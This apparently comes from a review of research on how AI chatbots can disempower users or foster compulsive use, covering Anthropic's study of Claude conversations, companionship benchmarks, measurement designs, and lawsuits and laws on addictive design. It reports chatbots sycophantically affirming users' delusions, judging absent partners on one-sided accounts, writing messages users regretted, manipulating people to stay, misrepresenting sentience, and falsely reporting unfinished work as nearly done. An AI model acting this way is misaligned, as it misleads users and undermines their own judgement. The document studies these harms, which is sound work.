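The trials of friendly chatbots measured mood, loneliness and attachment, but not whether people became less able to make their own decisions and act on them, which is link 4 of the chain. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the main attempt to look for this in ordinary use. The researchers analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

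### False beliefs, borrowed values and regretted actions

Sharma and colleagues studied "situational disempowerment", the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions go against their values.

The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife when that isn't really their view. Or the person might be short of time and let the chatbot write a public comment that misstates their position.

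This is narrower than disempowerment as a lasting loss, because it can end after one bad decision. It also overlaps only partly with loss of agency, since a person with false beliefs can still decide by their own judgement and act on the decision. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user truly valued, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but patients are disempowered only if the doctor acts against what the patients consider their own interests.

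The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as the user regretting a message they had sent. These counts are probably too low, because many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice never go back to tell it.

They also looked for four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make it more likely:

- authority projection, where the user treats the chatbot as a superior, such as a mentor or even a "Master"
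- attachment, where the user treats it as a partner or close friend
- reliance and dependency, where the user has trouble functioning without it
- vulnerability, where the user is isolated, in crisis or going through a major upheaval

### How Claude rated the conversations

To protect privacy, AI models rather than researchers read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that had little to do with the subject, such as requests for help with code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total.

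A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe for the three kinds of distortion and the four amplifying factors. For value judgements, occasionally asking Claude's opinion counts as mild, regularly asking it to settle what is right or wrong as moderate, and trusting only its ethical guidance as severe. If the potential for distortion was at least moderate, Opus also looked for signs that the user had actually been affected. It then summarized what had happened, and software grouped similar summaries so the researchers could read about common patterns without seeing anyone's chat.

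To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because on a four-level scale, a judge who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except the severe cases. In a separate check, the first filter wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

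### Rare in each conversation, common in total

The table combines the study's results with more detailed figures from Anthropic's summary of it.

| Share of conversations | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
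| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) |

Severe vulnerability was more common, at about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200, and severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500. The more severe an amplifying factor was, the more often Opus found disempowerment potential and signs of actual disempowerment.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The overall averages are low partly because software conversations made up about 40% of all use.

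Sharma and colleagues then considered a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which they think is a conservative figure for the most popular chatbots. At Claude's rates, about 76,000 conversations a day would involve severe reality distortion potential, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. By the same arithmetic, about 48,000 would contain signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief.

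These are numbers of conversations, not people. The 76,000 daily conversations could come from the same people every day or from different people each day, which would add up to nearly 28 million people in a year. The data don't show whether a small group is in serious trouble or a large group were each misled once, and those are very different problems. Other chatbots may have higher or lower rates than Claude.

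Mistakes by the AI judge, Opus, affect the rarest categories most. About 1,140 conversations received a severe rating for reality distortion, or 1% of those Opus read. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in 200, about half of the severe cases would be errors. A check of 50 conversations is too small to rule out that error rate.

### Users asked for it, and approved

In the cases of reality distortion, Claude often agreed too readily with what users already believed, including that they were prophets or that intelligence agencies were stalking them. It seldom made things up. The most common subject of these distortions was what somebody else was thinking or feeling.

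In cases involving value judgements, users asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story. In cases involving actions, Claude wrote complete messages for users to send to people they were dating, sometimes telling them to wait three or four hours before replying. Some users sent these messages and immediately regretted it, and one group of summaries includes the complaint "it wasn't me".

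Anthropic stresses that users were rarely passive victims of manipulation. They asked Claude what to do, and it told them instead of helping them work out what they wanted. This differs from the companion apps that tried to stop people from leaving, and a person could lose some agency this way without using the chatbot more than they intended.

Users also tended to like these conversations. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

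These results don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Few users rate their chats, and those who do may be unusual. A rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. But the results suggest that if a developer rewarded a model for thumbs-ups, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update, training could favour disempowering replies.

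Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used Claude to create 360 conversations that invited disempowering answers, such as ones in which a user asked to be told what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger groups of them. Chai chose its chatbot's replies in much the same way.

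Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of replies are disempowering and the preference model picks one reply from each set of four. If it didn't distinguish between the two kinds, it would pick a disempowering reply 40% of the time. If it always avoided disempowering replies, it would pick one only when all four were disempowering, or 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). If it always favoured them, it would pick one whenever at least one of the four was disempowering, or 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴).

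The real preference model came closest to the last case. Choosing from more replies didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. So this model didn't push Claude towards disempowering people, as thumbs-ups might, but it didn't reliably penalize such replies either. The result is somewhat uncertain because the AI grader was inconsistent. It sometimes judged two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

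Developers can train against one part of the problem, sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't.

Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations in which users pressured Claude about a relationship, and had another copy of Claude grade the replies. Sycophancy in relationship advice fell by half between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Other things changed between the two models, so this training may not have caused the whole drop. The training also wouldn't stop people from asking Claude to make their decisions for them.

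### The increase during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used the rated conversations to look for a trend. The share of these with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The increase began soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened over several months, and a change caused only by new models should have appeared more suddenly. People also started asking more about risky subjects, but the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their chats.

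Better models alone could have produced an increase. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, and another 300 are complaints about simple mistakes. If the mistakes disappear and nobody rates those chats any more, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to about 7%, even though the number hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues think several of these causes probably acted together, but they can't say how much each contributed.

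### Months of use, seen one chat at a time

Compulsive use develops over weeks or months, but the researchers analysed each conversation separately. Some of the summaries still suggest compulsive use. One group of users kept asking for reassurance after promising to stop, and admitted that they couldn't help it. But the analysis doesn't show whether they came back the next day or had tried to give up Claude altogether.

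*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can be missed by studying conversations one at a time. It examines the chat histories of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The typical conversation had only 14 messages, but the average history had more than 20,000. One user kept pasting the same text into new conversations to bring back a chatbot's personality, a habit that would be hard to recognize from any single conversation.

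After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages. Romance may prolong conversations, or people may become romantic when they are already having a long one. These 19 people were also extreme cases, so their histories can't show how common such behaviour is.

Moore and colleagues also used an AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to label the messages, and they advise caution about any percentages produced this way. When two of them checked the 133 messages the model had flagged as expressing violent thoughts, they found that only 82 did.

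Another problem is that Sharma and colleagues used a Claude model to judge other Claude models. It could be too lenient if it shares their habits, but it could also be too harsh. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool's descriptions of groups of conversations sometimes "assume the worst" and make minor problems sound serious. This casts more doubt on the vivid summaries than on the percentages, since Opus could rate a conversation as "none".

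Anthropic (2026) has since let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude conversations. A Stanford team found that more than half of conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it word for word. This suggests that most people who delegate important work stay in charge of it. The outside teams weren't allowed to see the conversations, so they had to rely on Claude's reading of them.

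### People who feel more capable

Handing a decision to someone else can be reasonable. Sharma and colleagues accept this and suggest that the high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A shy man who asks Claude to write a message to someone he likes may get the help he wanted, but the study would still count his request towards disempowerment potential if he regularly made such requests.

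*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used chatbots every day, through video diaries, long interviews at home or work, and follow-up calls with some of them. Participants most often said that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. One father said it had taught him enough about autism to judge whether his son's clinicians were any good.

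People kept using AI because of these gains, even when it failed them badly. A business owner called Rhonda (all names are pseudonyms) asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in more important ways, including to escape a religious cult.

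The people with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. Angela, for example, had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. She called her chatbot her "big sister" and said it had replaced her best friend. She credited it with helping her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired.

Claude Opus would probably have rated Angela's chats as showing vulnerability and attachment, and perhaps as having potential to distort her actions, but Angela saw them as the reason she had taken control of her life. Which description is right depends on whether her manager was abusive and whether she is still glad she left her partner, which can't be determined from a transcript.

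Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that people can feel more capable without being more capable. A woman called Lila got stuck in a loop where she kept asking ChatGPT to revise her work emails, then blamed herself for wasting time. Travis, who used AI to analyse data, caught himself wanting to ask it for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". The researchers chose people who already used AI every day, so they would have missed anyone who had tried it and given up. Google, which makes a competing chatbot, funded the study.

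Satisfaction with AI goes well beyond this small group. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,025 Americans, 79% said AI had been a positive influence on their life overall and about 4% said it had been negative. These answers are good evidence that most people don't feel disempowered, but they can't rule out the kind of harm that Sharma and colleagues found in users with false beliefs, who also rated their conversations highly.

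The people Beacock and colleagues interviewed rarely felt any more able to influence institutions or the course of AI. Elsa, an actor and support worker in Berlin, said "I can't stop it" when describing how powerless she felt about what AI would do to society.

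## Tests that could detect compulsion before and after release

The study of Claude conversations didn't follow people over time, so it couldn't test for compulsive use. A developer or regulator can detect compulsive use only by knowing what people meant to do as well as what they did. Nobody can know that before a product has users, so tests before release look for replies that might make it hard for someone to leave a conversation.

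### Scoring replies before release

Developers usually look for such replies with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts and a fixed way of scoring the answers. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test for six manipulative behaviours, including user retention. In one retention prompt, a person who has had a rough day and has nobody to talk to asks the chatbot to chat for a bit. AI judges decide whether the chatbot tried to foster a sense of friendship in each reply, and the score is the share of replies in which it did.

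The average across 14 models from 2023 and 2024 was 77%, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. A warm reply to a lonely person can count against a model on this test. Kran and colleagues didn't check whether such replies made anyone stay longer.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) scored AI replies both for encouraging companionship and for setting boundaries. It used 368 prompts based on Reddit posts about AI companionship, and an AI judge assessed each reply. Flattery, human-like claims and attempts to prolong the conversation counted as encouraging companionship. Refusing to play a person and pointing the user towards other people counted as setting boundaries.

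All four models tested encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 encouraged it most and Phi-4 least. The models set boundaries less often when users seemed more vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship, but it and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries with users who mentioned things like grief or loneliness.

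*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models support people's agency, using 500 prompts for each of six behaviours. Each reply starts with 10 points and loses points for each listed fault. For example, when a student asks for guidance but not the answer, a model loses 7 points for giving the answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions. Across 25 models, the average score was 34% for encouraging learning, 39% for leaving important decisions to the user and 33% for keeping social boundaries, such as declining to become the user's partner.

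Scores on social boundaries fell from about 90% for Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4 models. A developer therefore can't assume that a new version will behave as well as the last one. People also disagree about what counts as supporting agency, and the AI judge matched the average human rating more closely than individual humans did.

Companies have since replaced most of these models. *UXBench Pro* (2026) tested newer ones on simulated users and found that Claude Opus 4.8 ended 66.7% of its first replies with an offer, compared with 35.2% for the next-highest model. Hiniker and colleagues list closing offers among the ways chatbots prolong conversations. But more simulated users left satisfied with Claude Opus 4.8 than with any other model, and more gave up on it, so its offers may have helped some and discouraged others. The pattern may partly reflect how the researchers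 programmed the simulated users to stop.

### The same message, later in a conversation

These benchmarks mostly test a model's reply to a single message, but a model may answer the same message differently later in a conversation. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, had an AI play users who made equally personal disclosures after different conversations. Some had already shared painful feelings over several messages, while others had kept to lighter subjects. The models' replies differed, especially in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. These differences shrank after four more messages of light conversation, but most were still detectable.

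*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) reports a slower change, in which companion chatbots came to probe less, over four weeks, into what users told them. Changes in what users brought to the conversations didn't explain the decline.

Longer tests can detect some of this. In *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, an AI plays people seeking help and improvises whole conversations. Its 19 measures include whether the chatbot fosters dependency. But a simulated user doesn't lose sleep, or delete an app and download it again a week later, so testing for those effects requires following real users.

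### Six measurements after release

Companies already track whether people come back, but often in ways that can't show why. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes an AI system that answers questions about sports data. The share of users who returned exactly seven days after their first visit was 2.39 times as high in October 2026 as in July. The developers acknowledge that their upgrade to the system may not explain all of the increase, because the two months fell in different phases of the competition.

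A holdout solves that problem. The company keeps a randomly chosen group of users on the old version for, say, six months, so the sporting calendar affects both groups equally. If people on the new version return more often, the upgrade is probably the reason. That still doesn't show whether they wanted to return, so the company also has to ask them.

To test what happens when people go without the product, the company can pause it for a week for a random selection of consenting users, then compare them with users who carried on. Breaks can hurt people who are attached to a chatbot. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of grief, anxiety and sleep problems among users of the companion app Soulmate when it shut down. A gentler test would show randomly chosen users the suggested break that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed.

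The company can ask people each Sunday how much they want to use the product that week and compare the answers with its logs. The question has to be about what people want rather than what they expect, because people can often predict their own overuse, as phone users did in an experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

The company can also ask people to rate a conversation when it ends and again a few days later, by which time they may have acted on the advice or regretted staying up to chat. It can record how long users stay after saying goodbye, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and track what share of messages comes from the heaviest 1% of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest ChatGPT users had more emotional conversations, sometimes using pet names for the chatbot.

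| Measurement | Result that would suggest compulsive use | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Long holdout | People on the new version use it more, and more of them say they use it too much | It does more than the old one, and their idea of the right amount is out of date |
| Random break | People say they were better off without it, then go straight back to their old level | They have work to catch up on |
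| Planned against actual use | People go over their own target week after week | A deadline or an illness changed their plans |
| Later against immediate ratings | Ratings fall after a few days, but use doesn't | The advice turned out badly, or any good mood fades |
| Time from goodbye to leaving | People stay longer and later wish they had left | They were being polite, or remembered another question |
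| Share of use from the heaviest users | The share rises, and these users say they want to cut down | A few people have started using it for their jobs |

A holdout controls for deadlines, politeness and fading moods, because these affect people on both versions. It can't rule out that the new version is simply more useful. To check that, the company could offer both groups time limits, as Allcott and colleagues did with phone users, and compare how many people in each group turn them on.

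Logs can also help identify which chatbot behaviors to investigate. Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. As with romantic messages, this doesn't show which causes which, but a company could test whether such claims prolong conversations by removing them for a random group of users.

### How many people a test needs

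Suppose 20% of people use the old version of a chatbot more than they intend, and the new version will raise this to 22% after six months. (These figures are invented.) The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.22. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real one. So

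n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1716) / 0.0004 ≈ 6,500

The company can learn what people intended only by asking them. If one in five people answers the survey, it has to invite 32,500 people per group, or 65,000 in total. For an app with 10 million users, that is 0.65% of them, so the survey's size is a poor reason not to run the test.

Suppose the company instead runs an ordinary two-week A/B test. If overuse builds up evenly over the six months, it will have risen by only about 0.15 points when the test ends. With 6,500 people per group, the company would have about a 6% chance of finding a significant difference, barely higher than if the new version had no effect. To detect a rise that small reliably, it would need more than a million answers per group. Even then, the rise would look too small to worry about, because a two-week test can't show that overuse is still climbing.

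The company also has to survey everyone it assigned to each group, including people who have since quit. If 200 of 1,000 users overuse the product and 200 light users leave, the share of remaining users who overuse it rises from 20% to 25%, even though nobody's behaviour has become more compulsive.

An average can also hide a severe effect on a few people. The same 2-point rise could come entirely from one-tenth of users, if their rate of overuse doubled from 20% to 40%. If the company could identify these users in advance, it would need only about 80 of them per group to detect the increase. That is a good reason to decide before the test which users might be at risk, such as people who say they are lonely, and to report their results separately.

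### Reading conversations for signs of overreliance

Surveys are slow, so researchers have also tried to detect problems in users' conversations with chatbots. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They listed 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as letting the chatbot judge whether one's feelings are justified, and had people mark each message that showed one.

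At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the chat histories, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. The behaviours include sharing details of one's private life and treating the chatbot as a real companion, which Nguyen and colleagues don't consider harmful in themselves, so the 63.2% isn't a rate of overreliance. They found signs of harm connected to the chatbot in 10.5% of the histories. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him and became more distressed when it responded by asking his name.

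Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether openly available AI models could find the same behaviours. At least one setup worked satisfactorily for 12 of the 14. The two exceptions were users saying they no longer need to talk to other people, which appeared five times, and users compulsively returning to the chatbot, which appeared once. Human readers also agreed less about compulsive return than about any other overreliance behaviour. The detectors therefore missed the behaviour closest to link 3 of the chain. To find it, they suggest, researchers will need usage records and users' own reports.

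The researchers also had little chance to see it in their data. Among the 63 people whose chats had usable timestamps, half had histories covering a few hours or less. The researchers also left out 41 histories that were entirely role-play, because a character's feelings may not be the user's. This made sense for studying emotional reliance, but more than half of the classified cases in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* involved role-play.

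The detectors' flags would also be wrong much more often in real use than in the test, where one message in five showed the behaviour. In the donated chats, users let the chatbot judge their feelings in only about 0.7% of messages. Suppose a detector catches 90% of such messages and wrongly flags 2% of all others. In the test, 92% of its flags would be right. In 10,000 ordinary messages, it would flag about 63 correctly and 199 wrongly, so only 24% of its flags would be right.

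A mistaken flag can do harm if it leads the app to interrupt a relationship the user finds supportive. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want the app to have stronger evidence before it responds more intrusively. Repeated flags might justify asking the user what they think before the chatbot gives its opinion, but the app shouldn't cut anyone off because of an automatic flag alone.

### What OpenAI publishes

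OpenAI looks for emotional reliance in ChatGPT conversations. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened attachment.

OpenAI looks for signs such as exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Someone who stays up until three every night asking about Roman history might not count, even if they wanted to stop. The company warns that because these cases are so rare, small changes in method can greatly alter its estimates. It also says it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. The Claude study counted conversations rather than people or messages, so we can't compare its rate of severe attachment directly with OpenAI's figures.

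OpenAI also publishes scores from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance. An October 2025 update to GPT-5 raised the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules from 50% to 97%. OpenAI estimated that rule-breaking replies became about 80% less common in real use. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they reviewed.

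OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 system card*, a safety report published with that model, added emotional reliance to the company's standard tests before release. OpenAI's *GPT-Live*, a similar report on its voice models, gives scores on these tests of 0.91 for the main model and 0.89 for a smaller one, up from 0.72 for each predecessor. OpenAI chose hard prompts for the tests, so the scores don't describe ordinary conversations.

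These scores all measure what the model writes. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, the test checks that the model doesn't produce content that breaks the company's rules on unhealthy dependence. A model could score 97% while many of its users keep talking to it longer than they want to. OpenAI has started to look for risks that become clear only over time, but according to its *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations*, this work so far covers only self-harm and harm to others.

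### Gaming, privacy and who would hold the data

A developer that trains its model to score well on a published benchmark may improve the score without helping users. In INTIMA, a reply can earn credit for pointing the user towards other people, so a developer could add a line about calling a friend to every message and change nothing else. o3-mini came close to this in one reply, where it validated a user's preference for AI companionship at length and mentioned other support only briefly.

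Sturgeon and colleagues ask developers not to treat their scores as targets. Kran and colleagues warn that someone could use DarkBench to train manipulative behaviour into a model. Independent testers could make tests harder to game by keeping some prompts secret and changing them regularly.

Companies can game measurements of users too. If a regulator looked only at how long people stay after saying goodbye, a company could have its chatbot use tactics to keep them talking earlier in the conversation. Users' reports about their own use are harder to fake when an outside body chooses the questions and sends the survey.

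Detectors that read conversations pose a bigger threat to privacy, since they work best on the most intimate messages. Those messages often describe partners and relatives who never agreed to take part. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models on their own computers so that no outside company saw the chats. They also warn that a company could reuse signs of reliance to increase engagement. A company could use a list of users who find it very hard to leave to sell them extra messages.

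Most of the measurements above don't require anyone to read a conversation. For the six-month test, an independent auditor could send the survey and give the regulator three numbers for each group: how many people it asked, how many answered, and how many used the product more than they intended. The company would keep the logs, but the auditor would need the right to check them and to confirm that the groups were random. Otherwise the company could leave its most troubled users out of the test.

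## Court verdicts and laws against addictive design

A company that finds a lot of compulsive use of its product can still leave the product unchanged unless a court or regulator makes it act. Plaintiffs and governments have tried four approaches: making companies pay for harm, changing what their software optimizes for, limiting use, and requiring disclosures or reminders.

| Kind of limit | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on use |
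|---|---|---|---|
| Liability (Los Angeles verdict) | Meta and YouTube pay one user $6 million | Both companies are appealing | Unknown |
| Limit on the objective (EU case against TikTok) | The EU wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to choose videos | Preliminary finding, no fine yet | None yet |
| Limit on use (China, companion apps) | Reminders after two hours, and intervention on signs of dependence | In force since 15 July 2026 | Unknown |
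| Limit on use (China, video games) | Minors may play online for three hours in an ordinary week | In force since September 2021 | No drop in heavy play after a looser cap in 2019 |
| Disclosure and reminders (New York and California) | Companion chatbots tell users that they are AI, with reminders every three hours for all users in New York and for minors in California | In force since November 2025 (New York) and January 2026 (California) | Unknown |

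### The Los Angeles verdict

Kaley, a 20-year-old from Chico, California, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. She testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, withdrew from friends and family, and struggled to concentrate on school. She said she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in her appearance.

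On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was 70%, or $4.2 million. TikTok and Snapchat had settled with the plaintiff before the trial.

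Such cases rarely reach a jury, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore sued over features the companies had built themselves, namely infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. They argued that these features made the apps defective products, just as bad brakes make a car defective, and that the companies knew about the danger. The jurors voted ten to two to answer yes to every question about negligence and failure to warn, according to Good Morning America.

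The trial produced some direct evidence for link 1 of the chain, that companies optimize for engagement. An internal Meta document said that to win teenagers, the company had to "bring them in as tweens". According to Michigan Public, another memo said 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked on the witness stand why people would keep using a product if they felt they weren't having a good experience. One answer is Kleinberg and colleagues' example of a guest who keeps eating from a bowl of chips while wishing someone would take it away.

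The companies' main defence was that no scientific proof links social media to mental illness. They also pointed to medical records suggesting that Kaley had suffered abuse at home, and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. But the jury had to decide whether the apps were a "substantial factor" in what happened to her, not whether they were the only or main cause.

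Jurors therefore answered a different question from the one researchers disagree about, which is whether "addiction" describes many users or very few. The verdict could be right or wrong about Kaley regardless of how many other people social media harms. It supports links 3 and 4 for one person, based mostly on her own testimony.

### Can a court separate design from speech?

On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Meta and Google a new trial. According to Sunil's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026), she held that Section 230 doesn't cover the companies' own design choices and noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. Meta replied that the plaintiffs were trying to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment's free speech protections. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins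 Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Meta reasonably argues that any harm from infinite scroll depends partly on the content, since nobody would get hooked on scrolling through bus timetables. The plaintiffs' best reply is that a product can be defective even if it is dangerous only in combination with something else, as bad brakes are dangerous only when the car is moving. Meta controls whether the feed ends, even though it doesn't write the posts.

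A 2024 California law bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent and also restricts showing them how many likes a post has. In September 2025 a federal appeals court found that displaying like counts is speech, and that the restriction failed the strictest constitutional test. California therefore can't easily ban a feature that Kaley described as part of her compulsion. The court left the feed restriction in place for now because NetChoice, the industry group that sued, didn't have standing to challenge it.

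Feeds ranked purely by engagement may be easier to regulate than feeds that reflect a company's editorial views. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated choosing posts under a platform's content standards as expression, but it expressly did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' online behavior. A company that defends its algorithm by saying it only gives people what they click on could weaken its claim to free speech protection.

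Chatbots make it much harder to separate design from content. When a companion app answers a goodbye with "You're leaving already?", the sentence is itself the design feature. Section 230 gives the company less protection here, because the law covers material provided by others and the company's own model generated the reply. The free speech defence might be stronger, though. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death, declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question in that case.

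### Thousands of cases, and a slow remedy

Kaley's case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. Sunil counts more than 3,300 related suits in California's state courts and about 2,400 in federal court. If each ended with a $6 million award, the total would be about $34 billion. The actual total could be lower, because many plaintiffs may lose or settle for less, or higher, because school districts and states may have much larger claims. Still, the potential total shows why companies worth trillions of dollars would take a $6 million verdict seriously.

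Jury selection in the second Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, began on 28 October (Law360, *Jury Selection Starts In 2nd Social Media Bellwether In LA*). Meta settled two days later, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). A settlement compensates the plaintiff, but no jury then decides whether the design was defective.

In March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and failing to protect young users from sexual predators. In August a judge ordered it to pay another $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people, as the Associated Press reports in *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The March verdict was mainly about deception and predators rather than compulsive use, so adding it to Kaley's award would exaggerate what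 courts have decided about addictive design.

Liability gives a company a reason to look for harms that no regulator has thought to ban. It can also discourage the company from looking, because an internal study that finds compulsive use may be shown to a jury, as Meta's memos were. Liability also works slowly. Kaley first used YouTube about 14 years before the verdict, and a chatbot company might replace its model dozens of times in that period. The award itself compensates her but doesn't order either company to remove infinite scroll.

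### Europe's case against TikTok's addictive design

The European Union can act before anyone proves an injury. Article 34 of its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess how their design, including their recommender systems, contributes to serious risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The European Commission, which enforces the law, can find TikTok in breach for assessing the risks badly or doing too little to reduce them, without having to show that it made a particular child ill. Scientific uncertainty is therefore less of an obstacle than in court.

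On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender system. According to the announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. A Commission spokesperson said TikTok was the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU, and that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it (TRT World).

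These are signs of heavy use rather than proof of compulsion, but they are a sensible place to start looking.

The Commission also judged that TikTok's screen-time tools don't work because users can easily dismiss them, and that parents need time and skill to use its parental controls. It wants TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll and introduce effective breaks, including at night. Friction probably matters, since the voluntary limits that cut use by 16% in Allcott and colleagues' experiment usually made people wait before getting more time, whereas a pop-up that disappears with one tap doesn't delay them.

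TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Tech Policy Press and promised to challenge them by every means available.

### The November finding: what the feed optimizes for

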